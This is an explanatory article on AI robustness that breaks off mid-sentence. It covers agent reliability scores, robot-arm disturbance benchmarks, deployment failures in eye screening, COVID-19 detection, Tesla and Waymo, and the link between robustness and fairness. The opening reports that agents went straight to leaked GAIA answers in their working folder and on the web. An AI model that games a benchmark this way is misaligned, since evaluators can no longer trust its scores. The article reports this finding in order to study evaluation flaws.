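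Before the final version of the study, the team discovered that agents could look up the correct answers to GAIA questions. The answers were in a file in the agent's working folder and in a copy of the benchmark on the web, which many agents went straight to. Princeton reports that the team has closed the leaks it found. Such leaks can distort robustness scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that finds the answers has less need to understand a reworded question.

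The newest models in the tracker, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 (all from April and May 2026), are clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Overall reliability, which is the average of robustness, consistency and predictability, has risen much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. But robustness on GAIA improved over the whole two-year period, so the slow progress in the combined score comes mainly from consistency and predictability.

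### What the ratio hides

As with the apple packer's two models, the system that makes more mistakes can have the higher ratio. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one that stays at 50% scores 1.0.

The tracker contains a real example of this. One agent has an accuracy of 50.3% and an overall robustness of 0.99, while another has an accuracy of 79.1% and an overall robustness of 0.94. Their robustness scores for rewording are 0.96 and 0.85, which would put their accuracy on reworded tasks at roughly 48% and 67%, so the less robust agent is still far more likely to do what the user asked.

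The cap at 1 means that only losses count, as in Ben Braiek and Khomh's version of the definition. It also introduces a small bias, because chance will sometimes raise and sometimes lower the measured accuracy even if a disturbance has no real effect, and the cap removes only the gains. Chance matters with only 26 airline tasks, since one extra task that an agent always fails lowers its accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

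### Why capability and safety have separate scores

Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio to measure reliability separately from capability. Two agents can have the same accuracy, each completing 80% of their tasks, even if one always fails at the same tasks and the other fails at different ones each time. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, or ask its developers to fix them, but it can't do either with the second.

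A separate reliability score is useful even as models improve, because an agent can do very well on a benchmark and still lose accuracy when someone rephrases the tasks. The team acknowledges that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

This is a good argument for measuring robustness separately, but buyers still need to see the accuracy figures next to the ratios.

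The team also keeps safety out of the overall reliability score. To calculate the safety score, it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that behaved well in 99% of tasks and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would therefore score 0.99. If the same agent scored 0.78 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, its average would be 0.84. Including safety would raise that average to 0.88, despite the catastrophes.

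For this reason, the team treats safety as a separate condition an agent must meet, whatever its other scores. But the safety score of 0.99 looks reassuring too, so a buyer also needs to know the number of severe violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The team used GPT-4o to find violations in records of the agents' full conversations and actions. These records can show problems that the final database doesn't, such as a skipped identity check, but GPT-4o can make mistakes when judging them.

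### Robots disturbed before and during a task

Robots also have to deal with physical surroundings that can move while they work. Many researchers test robot arms on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". The models that control the arm turn camera images and the instruction into movements, and the best succeed in more than 97% of attempts.

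*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) begins with odd behaviour by these successful models. When the researchers removed the object, the arm still made the grasping movement. When they moved the object, the arm reached for where it usually stood in training. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the arm moved almost exactly as before. The researchers add that these examples alone don't prove that the models have memorised their movements.

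They therefore built a systematic test with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. A change before the start might be a displaced camera or an obstacle in the arm's path. During the task, the target might move, something might block the view, or the robot's commands might arrive late. The researchers watched recordings in six rounds to check that the tasks were still possible, then tested 17 models on eight tasks kept out of the training data. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

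| Model | No change | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 models, success rates fell by an average of 32 points for changes before the task started and 26.5 points for changes during it. A model's normal success rate did not fully predict its ranking under disturbance. FastWAM, for example, beat π0.5 when nothing changed but did worse under both sets of changes.

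The share of its normal success rate that a model keeps is more informative here than the number of percentage points it loses. When changes are made before the task starts, π0 loses the fewest points of all 17 models, about 25, because its normal success rate is lower. It keeps only 61% of that rate, while MolmoAct2 keeps 73% of its own.

The two sets contain different disturbances, so the smaller average loss during the task doesn't mean that changes are easier to handle then. Some disturbances have a match in the other set, and those comparisons give mixed results. When the researchers moved the place where LingBot-VA had to put an object, it succeeded in 56.7% of attempts if the move came before the start and 29.2% if it came during the task. When they changed the camera, the rates were 6.3% and 60.8% respectively. The later camera change may have done less harm because the robot had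 already done part of the work with a familiar view.

An average over so many disturbances can also hide near-total failure under one of them. Under one change to how the robot carries out its commands, 15 of the 17 models succeeded in at most 5% of attempts. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 72% and 87%.

Rewording the instructions was the hardest of the three tests for language-model agents, but it had little effect on most of the robots. Eleven of the 17 models succeeded in at least 90% of attempts with a reworded instruction. This result may overstate how well the models follow instructions, because a model that makes the same movements when given meaningless text will pass any rewording test. To detect such models, testers also need to give instructions that call for a different action.

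### Can robots respond to what has changed?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests whether robots use new information after a disturbance. Some robots continued to receive live camera images, while others kept receiving the last image from before the disturbance. When the target moved midway, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with live images and in none with the frozen image. Without a disturbance, live images raised its success rate by about 52 percentage points. The model clearly relied on its camera in normal conditions, but it rarely adjusted when the camera showed the target in a new position.

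The researchers also tried three ways to help five of the models after a disturbance. Pausing the robot raised four models' success rates by 19 to 28 points, to within 4 points of their normal level or slightly above it, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points. Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference to those four and also harmed OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run made all five worse on average, presumably because those movements no longer fitted the scene.

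The result for pausing is encouraging because pausing requires no new training. But the researchers knew when each disturbance occurred, so they could pause the robot at the right moment. A robot in a warehouse would first have to detect the change.

### What a success rate leaves out

A robot may still complete its task when its surroundings change, but move much less smoothly. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) studied how robot arms move in successful runs under seven disturbances, including changes to the camera, the lighting, the instruction and the arm's starting position. They fully tested two models, π0.5 and VLANeXt.

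The measures include how long a run takes, how much the gripper opens and closes, and how jerky the movement is. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk can wear out the machine. In one run, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. The benchmark scored this the same as any other success, but the drop showed up in the measures of jerk and gripper movement.

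The clearest comparison comes from a group of tasks in which the researchers moved the camera. The last three rows show the typical change in successful runs compared with those under normal conditions.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, normal camera | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Success rate, moved camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
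| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

Judged by the ratio of success rates, the two models were almost equally robust, at 0.71 and 0.69, but π0.5 took much longer to succeed and moved less smoothly. Across all 63 combinations of model, disturbance and task group, disturbances that caused more failures also tended to change the successful runs more, but the correlations were only moderate (0.56 for gripper movement and 0.52 for duration).

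Studying only successful runs can also mislead. Suppose a robot sometimes drops a bowl in good light, picks it up again and succeeds. If poor light makes the second attempt fail, these clumsy runs no longer count as successes, and the remaining successes look better. Higham and colleagues suggest this may be one reason successful runs sometimes became more alike under disturbance. In one group of tasks, changing the lighting reduced the variation in gripper movement by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt.

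All of these experiments took place in simulation. Their measures don't include collisions or grip force, so an arm could score well by moving smoothly and finishing on time even if it knocked over a glass.

### Does robustness to one change extend to others?

For most of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, a good score for handling tool faults gives almost no information about how well the agent handles rewording, so testing for one can't replace testing for the other. The two scores have a correlation of about 0.64, but this is largely because three agents did badly on both. The other 12 all score between 0.95 and 1.00 for faults, while their scores for rewording range from 0.80 to 0.96.

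Changes can also be harder to handle together than separately. In one experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts under one disturbance and 92.5% under another. With both, it succeeded in 12.5%, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the two caused failures independently. The other four models in the experiment also fell to between 9% and 13%.

Those figures are suspiciously close together. With eight test tasks, a model that always succeeded at one and always failed at the other seven would score exactly 12.5%. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any model, in which case the result reflects the test as much as the robots. Other combinations gave less uniform results. π0.5 coped well with either a restated instruction or a disturbance it had to recover from, but succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts when both occurred.

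Training can make a robot more robust, but it helps much more with some changes than others. After extra training on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, π0.5's average success rate on other tasks under five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Without those tests, the average gain would have been about 9 percentage points instead of 22. With displaced cameras, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

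Robots and other systems that learn by trial and error can also use training methods designed specifically for robustness. The classical approach seeks the policy π (the rule for choosing actions) that does best in the worst of a set of possible worlds:

maximise over π: minimum, over all P in the set, of J(π, P)

Here P describes how the world responds to actions, and J is the policy's expected total reward in that world. A robot trained for floors of varying slipperiness, for example, would get a policy suited to the most difficult floor in the set. As with adversarial training for images, this training does not protect against anything outside the chosen set, such as a dirty camera.

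Most methods aim at one kind of change. For example, ATLA trains an opponent that distorts what the system observes, while domain randomisation varies physical properties of the simulated world during training. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) brought 17 such methods into one software library and tested them under 273 combinations of disturbance settings. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew stronger.

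The kind of change a training method was designed for did not reliably predict which changes it handled well. A method may fail to help with that change, or may help with others its designers never considered. A company that expects its robots to work on wet floors can't safely rely on a method's intended purpose and has to test the trained robots on wet floors.

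## What happens when a deployed system meets conditions it was not built for?

A deployed system will eventually meet a disturbance its developers did not test, however many they tried. How much harm this causes depends on the model, the operating conditions its owners have declared, and the people who have to deal with its failures.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients may go blind if the damage isn't treated in time. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a system that screens eye photographs for this damage. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand.

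NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes field visits that lasted eight months. Poor lighting led to photographs that the system could not grade, which frustrated its users. Network problems delayed screenings, and some patients had to come back another day. The fieldwork also raised concerns that the time, cost and travel involved would be a hardship for patients.

The system failed mostly because it needed better light and a better network than some clinics had. Refusing a dark photograph is better than guessing, and the failure doesn't show that the model misread the photographs it accepted.

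Testing before release could have revealed this problem, but it would have taken more than an ordinary accuracy test. One large trial of an algorithm for this disease, on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, included only gradable images. If a system is right about 95% of gradable photographs but can't grade 200 of every 1,000, only 760 patients in 1,000 get a correct result. A clinic needs to know that figure, and a short trial in ordinary clinic rooms would probably have been enough to estimate it.

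### COVID-19 detectors and their shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such models relied on incidental features of the images instead of signs of disease, and so failed in new hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers gathered the training data. For example, suppose every COVID-19 image comes from hospital A, whose scanner takes sharp pictures, and every other image comes from hospital B, whose pictures are blurrier. A model that measures only sharpness will score 100% on test images from the same two hospitals. At hospital C, where one scanner takes all the X-rays, it will give nearly every patient the same answer.

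A test at hospital C would expose the shortcut. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing on outside data can't guarantee that a model relies on signs of the disease. If hospital D happened to use its sharper scanner for patients with suspected COVID-19, the model would pass by using the same shortcut.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models called detectives, which pick up incidental features such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can use such a feature to tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the rest, that feature is a shortcut in the dataset. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

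In this case the models themselves were faulty because of their data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcuts as a major reason. On this evidence, the main harm was wasted research rather than misdiagnosed patients.

### Driver assistance in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla added software meant to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

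The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the first findings. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or didn't alert the driver until just before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

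Nine crashes among about 2.4 million cars are hard to interpret. NHTSA points out that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without also knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions.

The defect is still only alleged in the official documents. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise and how much time passes between an alert and the handover to the driver. It then gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

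Tests before release could have included glare, fog and dust, which NHTSA calls relatively common. Tests on a track with measured fog would show how dense the fog must be before the system stops detecting the car ahead. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results from before and after the company switched to cameras alone, and these may show whether Tesla missed the problem or knew about it.

If NHTSA's concern is justified, the cameras performed poorly in glare and the system did not detect that it had left its operating conditions. The driver was supposed to take over at that point, but NHTSA thinks some drivers may not have known they needed to.

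### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

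Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the last will wait 12 minutes.

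Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city concedes that it can't always separate the effects of the cars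 from those of the power cut, but it thinks its staff were too busy to record every incident.

The failure here was mainly organisational. The rule for dark signals worked at most intersections, but Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. A test of one car at one dark signal would have gone well, so to find the problem Waymo would have had to simulate hundreds of cars requesting confirmation at once, or rehearse such an emergency with the city. Waymo also had a warning about the hotline in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

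Stanford CIS notes another effect of scale, that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

Both filings were submitted to a California Public Utilities Commission rulemaking, so they are arguments by interested parties, not findings of an investigation. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issue for the new rules, while the city asked for mandatory emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock, this time on Independence Day (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service the next month (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*,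 2026).

### More varied training

The first remedy is to train the model on a wider range of conditions. Developers can collect data in more places or alter the data they already have. For the eye clinics, they could darken copies of clear photographs and keep the original diagnoses, so that the model learns to give the same diagnosis in dim light. In adversarial training, a program searches for the alterations that cause the most error, and the model trains on the worst ones it can find.

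A darkened copy of a retinal photograph should keep the label "diseased" only if it still shows the disease. If the copy is too dark to show the retina, that label teaches the model to guess, so developers should label it "ungradable" instead.

More data helps only if it breaks the link between incidental features and the answer. Ten thousand extra images from hospitals A and B would strengthen the sharpness shortcut, but a few hundred patients from each hospital, both ill and healthy, would weaken it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly argues that more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, but less biased data can reduce them. Simulated disturbances also have limits, because improvements on artificially damaged inputs often don't carry over to new settings.

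### Declaring operating conditions

If a developer can't make a system work in some condition, the quickest remedy is often for the owner to stop using it there. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In November the company agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

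A regulator can also limit the conditions in which a system may operate. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes how Waymo stopped using highways and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents of its cars entering closed construction zones. Waymo later resumed highway driving, but its cars continued to enter these zones, and on 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

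Limits on weather or roads are fairly easy to enforce, because a company can check the forecast and keep its cars off certain roads. A limit on sudden glare is harder to enforce, because the system itself has to detect the glare. Developers also tend to define operating conditions for a single machine. Waymo had declared that each of its cars could handle a dark traffic signal, but its remote staff could not support hundreds of cars that encountered dark signals on the same evening.

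### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare them with the training data. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers before it chooses an answer. The developer stores these lists for the training images and measures how far each new image's list is from the nearest stored lists. The developer sets a distance threshold that, say, 95% of ordinary images fall within, and the system flags any image beyond it.

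Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces many false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 ordinary images, which is 495. Only 16% of the 590 flagged images are unfamiliar, and staff who have to check them all may start to ignore the warnings.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs will miss some changes. In a concept shift, such as the arrival of a new COVID-19 variant, the inputs can look familiar although the correct answers have changed. The detector may also fail when the model relies on a shortcut. The model's internal numbers may represent the sharpness of an X-ray well but the lungs poorly, so an unusual lung in a sharp image could seem familiar to the detector.

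### Declining to answer

A system can also decline cases in which it has low confidence, whether or not the input looks unusual. Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it instead declines the 200 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 60 of the errors, it makes 40 errors in the remaining 800 cases, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

Someone else now has to decide those 200 cases, and can also make mistakes. The system would have been wrong about 30% of them, or 60 cases. If a doctor is wrong about 10%, that makes 20 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 60. If the doctor also gets 30% wrong, because the cases are hard for everyone, the total is still 100 and the hospital has paid for 200 extra examinations.

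The benefit depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong, and a shift can make this untrue. In the table, the shift doubles the number of errors the system would make if it answered everything.

| Situation | Errors in 1,000 cases | Cases declined | Errors among declined cases | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 100 | 200 | 60 | 5% |
| After, confidence still useful | 200 | 400 | 150 | 8.3% |
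| After, confidence unrelated to errors | 200 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| After, errors more confident than correct answers | 200 | 200 | 20 | 22.5% |

In the second row, the system is less confident in the new conditions, so more cases fall below its threshold. It refers twice as many patients, but this prevents most of the damage. In the third row, referring cases has no effect on the error rate, because the system is in effect choosing the 200 cases at random. In the last row, referring cases raises the error rate, because the system refers cases it would have gotten right and keeps those it gets wrong.

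A shift can also make a system more confident overall. It might decline only 50 cases, with 10 errors among them, and still get 20% of the rest wrong. A manager who looked only at the number of declined cases would think the system had improved.

### Handing over and falling back

When a system declines a case, a person needs enough time and information to take over. A radiologist can look at a referred X-ray later that day, but a driver at 100 kilometres an hour who needs five seconds to understand the situation and react travels about 140 metres in that time. An alert one second before a collision is of little use, which is why NHTSA's questions about timing are important.

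If no person can respond in time, the system needs a fallback, an action that is safe without help, and it has to choose that action once it detects the danger. The San Antonio car slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, the cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. Better detection alone would not have corrected this defect, because it occurred after the cars had detected the water. The recall covered 3,791 units (NHTSA, 2026).

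Stopping is a good fallback for a factory robot, but it may be a bad one for a car on the road. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped, so the crashes can't be attributed to excessive caution, but they show how dangerous a stationary car can be. Pulling over is usually safer, but the car must still drive well enough to reach the side of the road.

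Remote help is a weak fallback if many machines need it at once. San Francisco therefore wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that set standards for remote staff and let local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency zone.

### Monitoring and retraining

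Owners can learn about new conditions by monitoring a system in use, and the law requires such monitoring for some systems. After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert can work within minutes because it doesn't depend on knowing which decisions were correct. Waymo also added a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer confirmation requests.

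Measuring errors takes longer, because someone has to find the correct answers. Suppose a hospital checks 200 of its system's answers every week and normally finds about 10 errors, give or take 3. If the error rate doubles, it will find about 20, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 checks a week, it would expect 2 or 3 errors before the change and 5 after, and might need several weeks to be sure the rate had risen. The sample should include answers in which the system was very confident, since many of the errors after a shift may be among them.

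Incomplete records weaken this remedy. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, so even Tesla may not have known how often the problem occurred.

Once the owners understand the change, they can collect new cases with correct answers and retrain the model. An update may improve performance in fog but reduce it in rain, so they should run the old tests as well as the new ones. Software engineers call such a loss a regression. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain what it meant by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents.

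### The cost of caution

Most of these remedies make a system stop, decline or stay at home more often, and that can also do harm. A patient whose photograph the system refuses may lose a day's work to travel to another appointment, or may not go. A simple rule weighs the two costs. The system should decline a case if

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of declining

If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should refer any case where its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If the two are equally bad, it should always answer.

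The rule treats each referral as equally disruptive, however many there are, which was not true in San Francisco. One car waiting a minute for confirmation is a small nuisance and might prevent a collision. When many cars wait at once, they delay one another and the remote staff, and the next car to stop may block an ambulance. A threshold that is sensible on a normal day can therefore be much too cautious in an emergency. Waymo's changes after the power cut follow this reasoning by letting the cars cross dark signals with fewer requests. The risk is that a car will proceed when a person would have told it to wait, and the fall in requests doesn't measure how often that happens.

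Precautions do less harm when they are taken early. A company can keep its cars off the road before a forecast storm, and people can make other plans, although those who depend on the service still lose it. Neither can prepare this way for a power cut that comes without warning.

To judge whether a system is too cautious, outsiders need to know how often it stops or declines, for how long, and how often it is wrong. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

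## How does robustness bear on fairness?

Fog, noise or a new scanner can raise a system's error rate much more for some people than for others, so a loss of robustness can also make the system less fair. Robustness and fairness are also related mathematically, because several definitions of fairness require an output to stay stable when something changes. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Group fairness usually requires comparable error rates, or comparable rates of favourable decisions, across groups.

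### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. They start from a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. A decision system M assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

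D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 65% and 75%.

Individual fairness requires a system to give similar outputs for similar people, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Robustness to small disturbances has the same form, except that it compares two versions of one input instead of two people. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the two requirements are equivalent. If a system is individually fair, changing anyone's features by a distance of at most ρ moves the output by at most Lρ, where L is a fixed number, and the reverse also holds.

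The definition uses probabilities, so the chance of approval can rise gradually from one applicant to the next. It therefore avoids Hornischer's all-or-nothing result for yes-or-no answers. But using probabilities also means that two identical applicants, each with a 50% chance of approval, can get opposite decisions.

### Changing a protected attribute

According to *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In the four-part definition of robustness, the target is the prediction, the modifier is a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, and the tolerance is zero.

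A fairness test has to change more than one entry in a person's record. A bank could replace "female" with "male" on an application and get the same score because its model ignores that entry. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this standard too permissive, because other entries, such as postcodes, can be highly correlated with ethnicity. A proper comparison also has to change whatever the attribute would have changed, perhaps the applicant's occupation or income.

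Testing whether a person's score would change if a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, were different requires a causal model of how that attribute affects the person's life. A hospital can image the same patient on two scanners, but nobody can rerun an applicant's life with a different ethnicity. Two analysts with different causal models can therefore disagree about whether the same score is fair, and no experiment on the applicant can settle the disagreement.

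### Changing the mix of groups

Group fairness is also a kind of stability, but here the change is in the make-up of the population. Taturyan and colleagues give the example of a model that makes a favourable prediction for 80% of people in one group and 40% in another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall rate of favourable predictions is

0.8 × (1 − π) + 0.4 × π = 0.8 − 0.4π

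As π, the share of the population in the group with the lower rate, goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. This 40-point drop is the largest possible change and equals the gap between the two groups' rates. The overall rate would stay constant only if both groups had the same rate, which is the definition of demographic parity.

Equal opportunity, another common form of group fairness, applies only to people for whom the correct decision is favourable, such as loan applicants who would repay. It requires the model to give a favourable decision to the same share of these people in every group. Taturyan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to requiring the model to be stable when the mix of groups among these people changes.

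Both results assume that the makeup of each group stays the same. They apply when a bank opens a branch in a town with more members of one group, but not when a recession affects one group's finances more than another's.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. A third approach to fairness chooses the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

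minimise over models: maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss for group g

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of training for the worst-off group to the philosopher John Rawls. The formula resembles the one for training a robot for the worst of several possible worlds, with groups of people in place of worlds.

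The error rate for the worst-served group also limits how high a model's overall error rate can go when the population changes. The overall rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the population, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 28%, the overall rate can't exceed 28% for any mix of the two, as long as the rates within the groups stay the same.

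This kind of training doesn't aim at equality. It will leave two groups with error rates of 5% and 12% if nothing can reduce the 12%. But making the better-served group worse off doesn't improve the training objective, whereas it does improve the score on some other measures of fairness.

### Where the analogy ends

An engineer can measure how far fog changes an image, but people often disagree about what makes two people similar. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out that a young, obese person and an old, fit person may have a similar risk of stroke, although their records look quite different. A model of stroke risk should treat them alike, while a model that recommends exercise probably shouldn't.

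Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Publishing the distance at least makes disagreement about it visible. But suppose a regulator measures job applicants' similarity by their past salaries. If employers underpaid women, equally able men and women will count as dissimilar, and the formula will permit treating them differently.

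A system can treat people consistently and still be unjust. Dwork and colleagues note that a system always satisfies their condition if it gives everyone the same outcome probabilities, so a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it. Likewise, a classifier that misclassifies 20% of one group and 5% of another, whatever the scanner or lighting, is robust to those changes but unfair under all of them.

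Speech technology researchers have often treated differences between dialects as a distribution shift that better training data should overcome. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, objects that this treats the way a group speaks as noise to reduce, when it may be a meaningful part of who the speakers are. The survey does not reject measuring error gaps, but it calls for attention to the social causes and meaning of unequal outcomes as well. Doing both seems reasonable, since a person whose words a system gets wrong has a practical complaint whatever the right theory of dialect is.

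### An unequal burden behind the average

Suppose a system serves two equally large groups, and a disturbance affects them as follows:

| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 5 points |
| Disturbed conditions | 90% | 72% | 81% | 18 points |

Among 1,000 people, errors rise from 75 to 190, and 90 of the 115 extra errors affect group B. Average accuracy falls by 11.5 points, while accuracy for group B falls by 18. At a tolerance of 12 points, the system therefore counts as robust if the target is average accuracy, but not if the target is accuracy for group B.

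The average understates the harm to the disadvantaged group even more when that group is small. If group B makes up a tenth of the users, average accuracy falls 6.3 points, from 94.5% to 88.2%, though its members are as badly off as when the group was larger. A tester who cares about fairness should therefore set a separate tolerance for each group.

The gap can grow even if the system was fair to begin with. In the example, group B loses 18 points and group A loses 5, so the gap grows by 13 points. If both groups had started at 95%, the same losses would have opened a 13-point gap that no test under normal conditions could have revealed.

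### Robustness bias

Two groups can have the same accuracy and still differ in how easily a disturbance changes their results. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They look at each input's distance from the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes. For a disturbance of size τ, the bias against or in favour of a group P is

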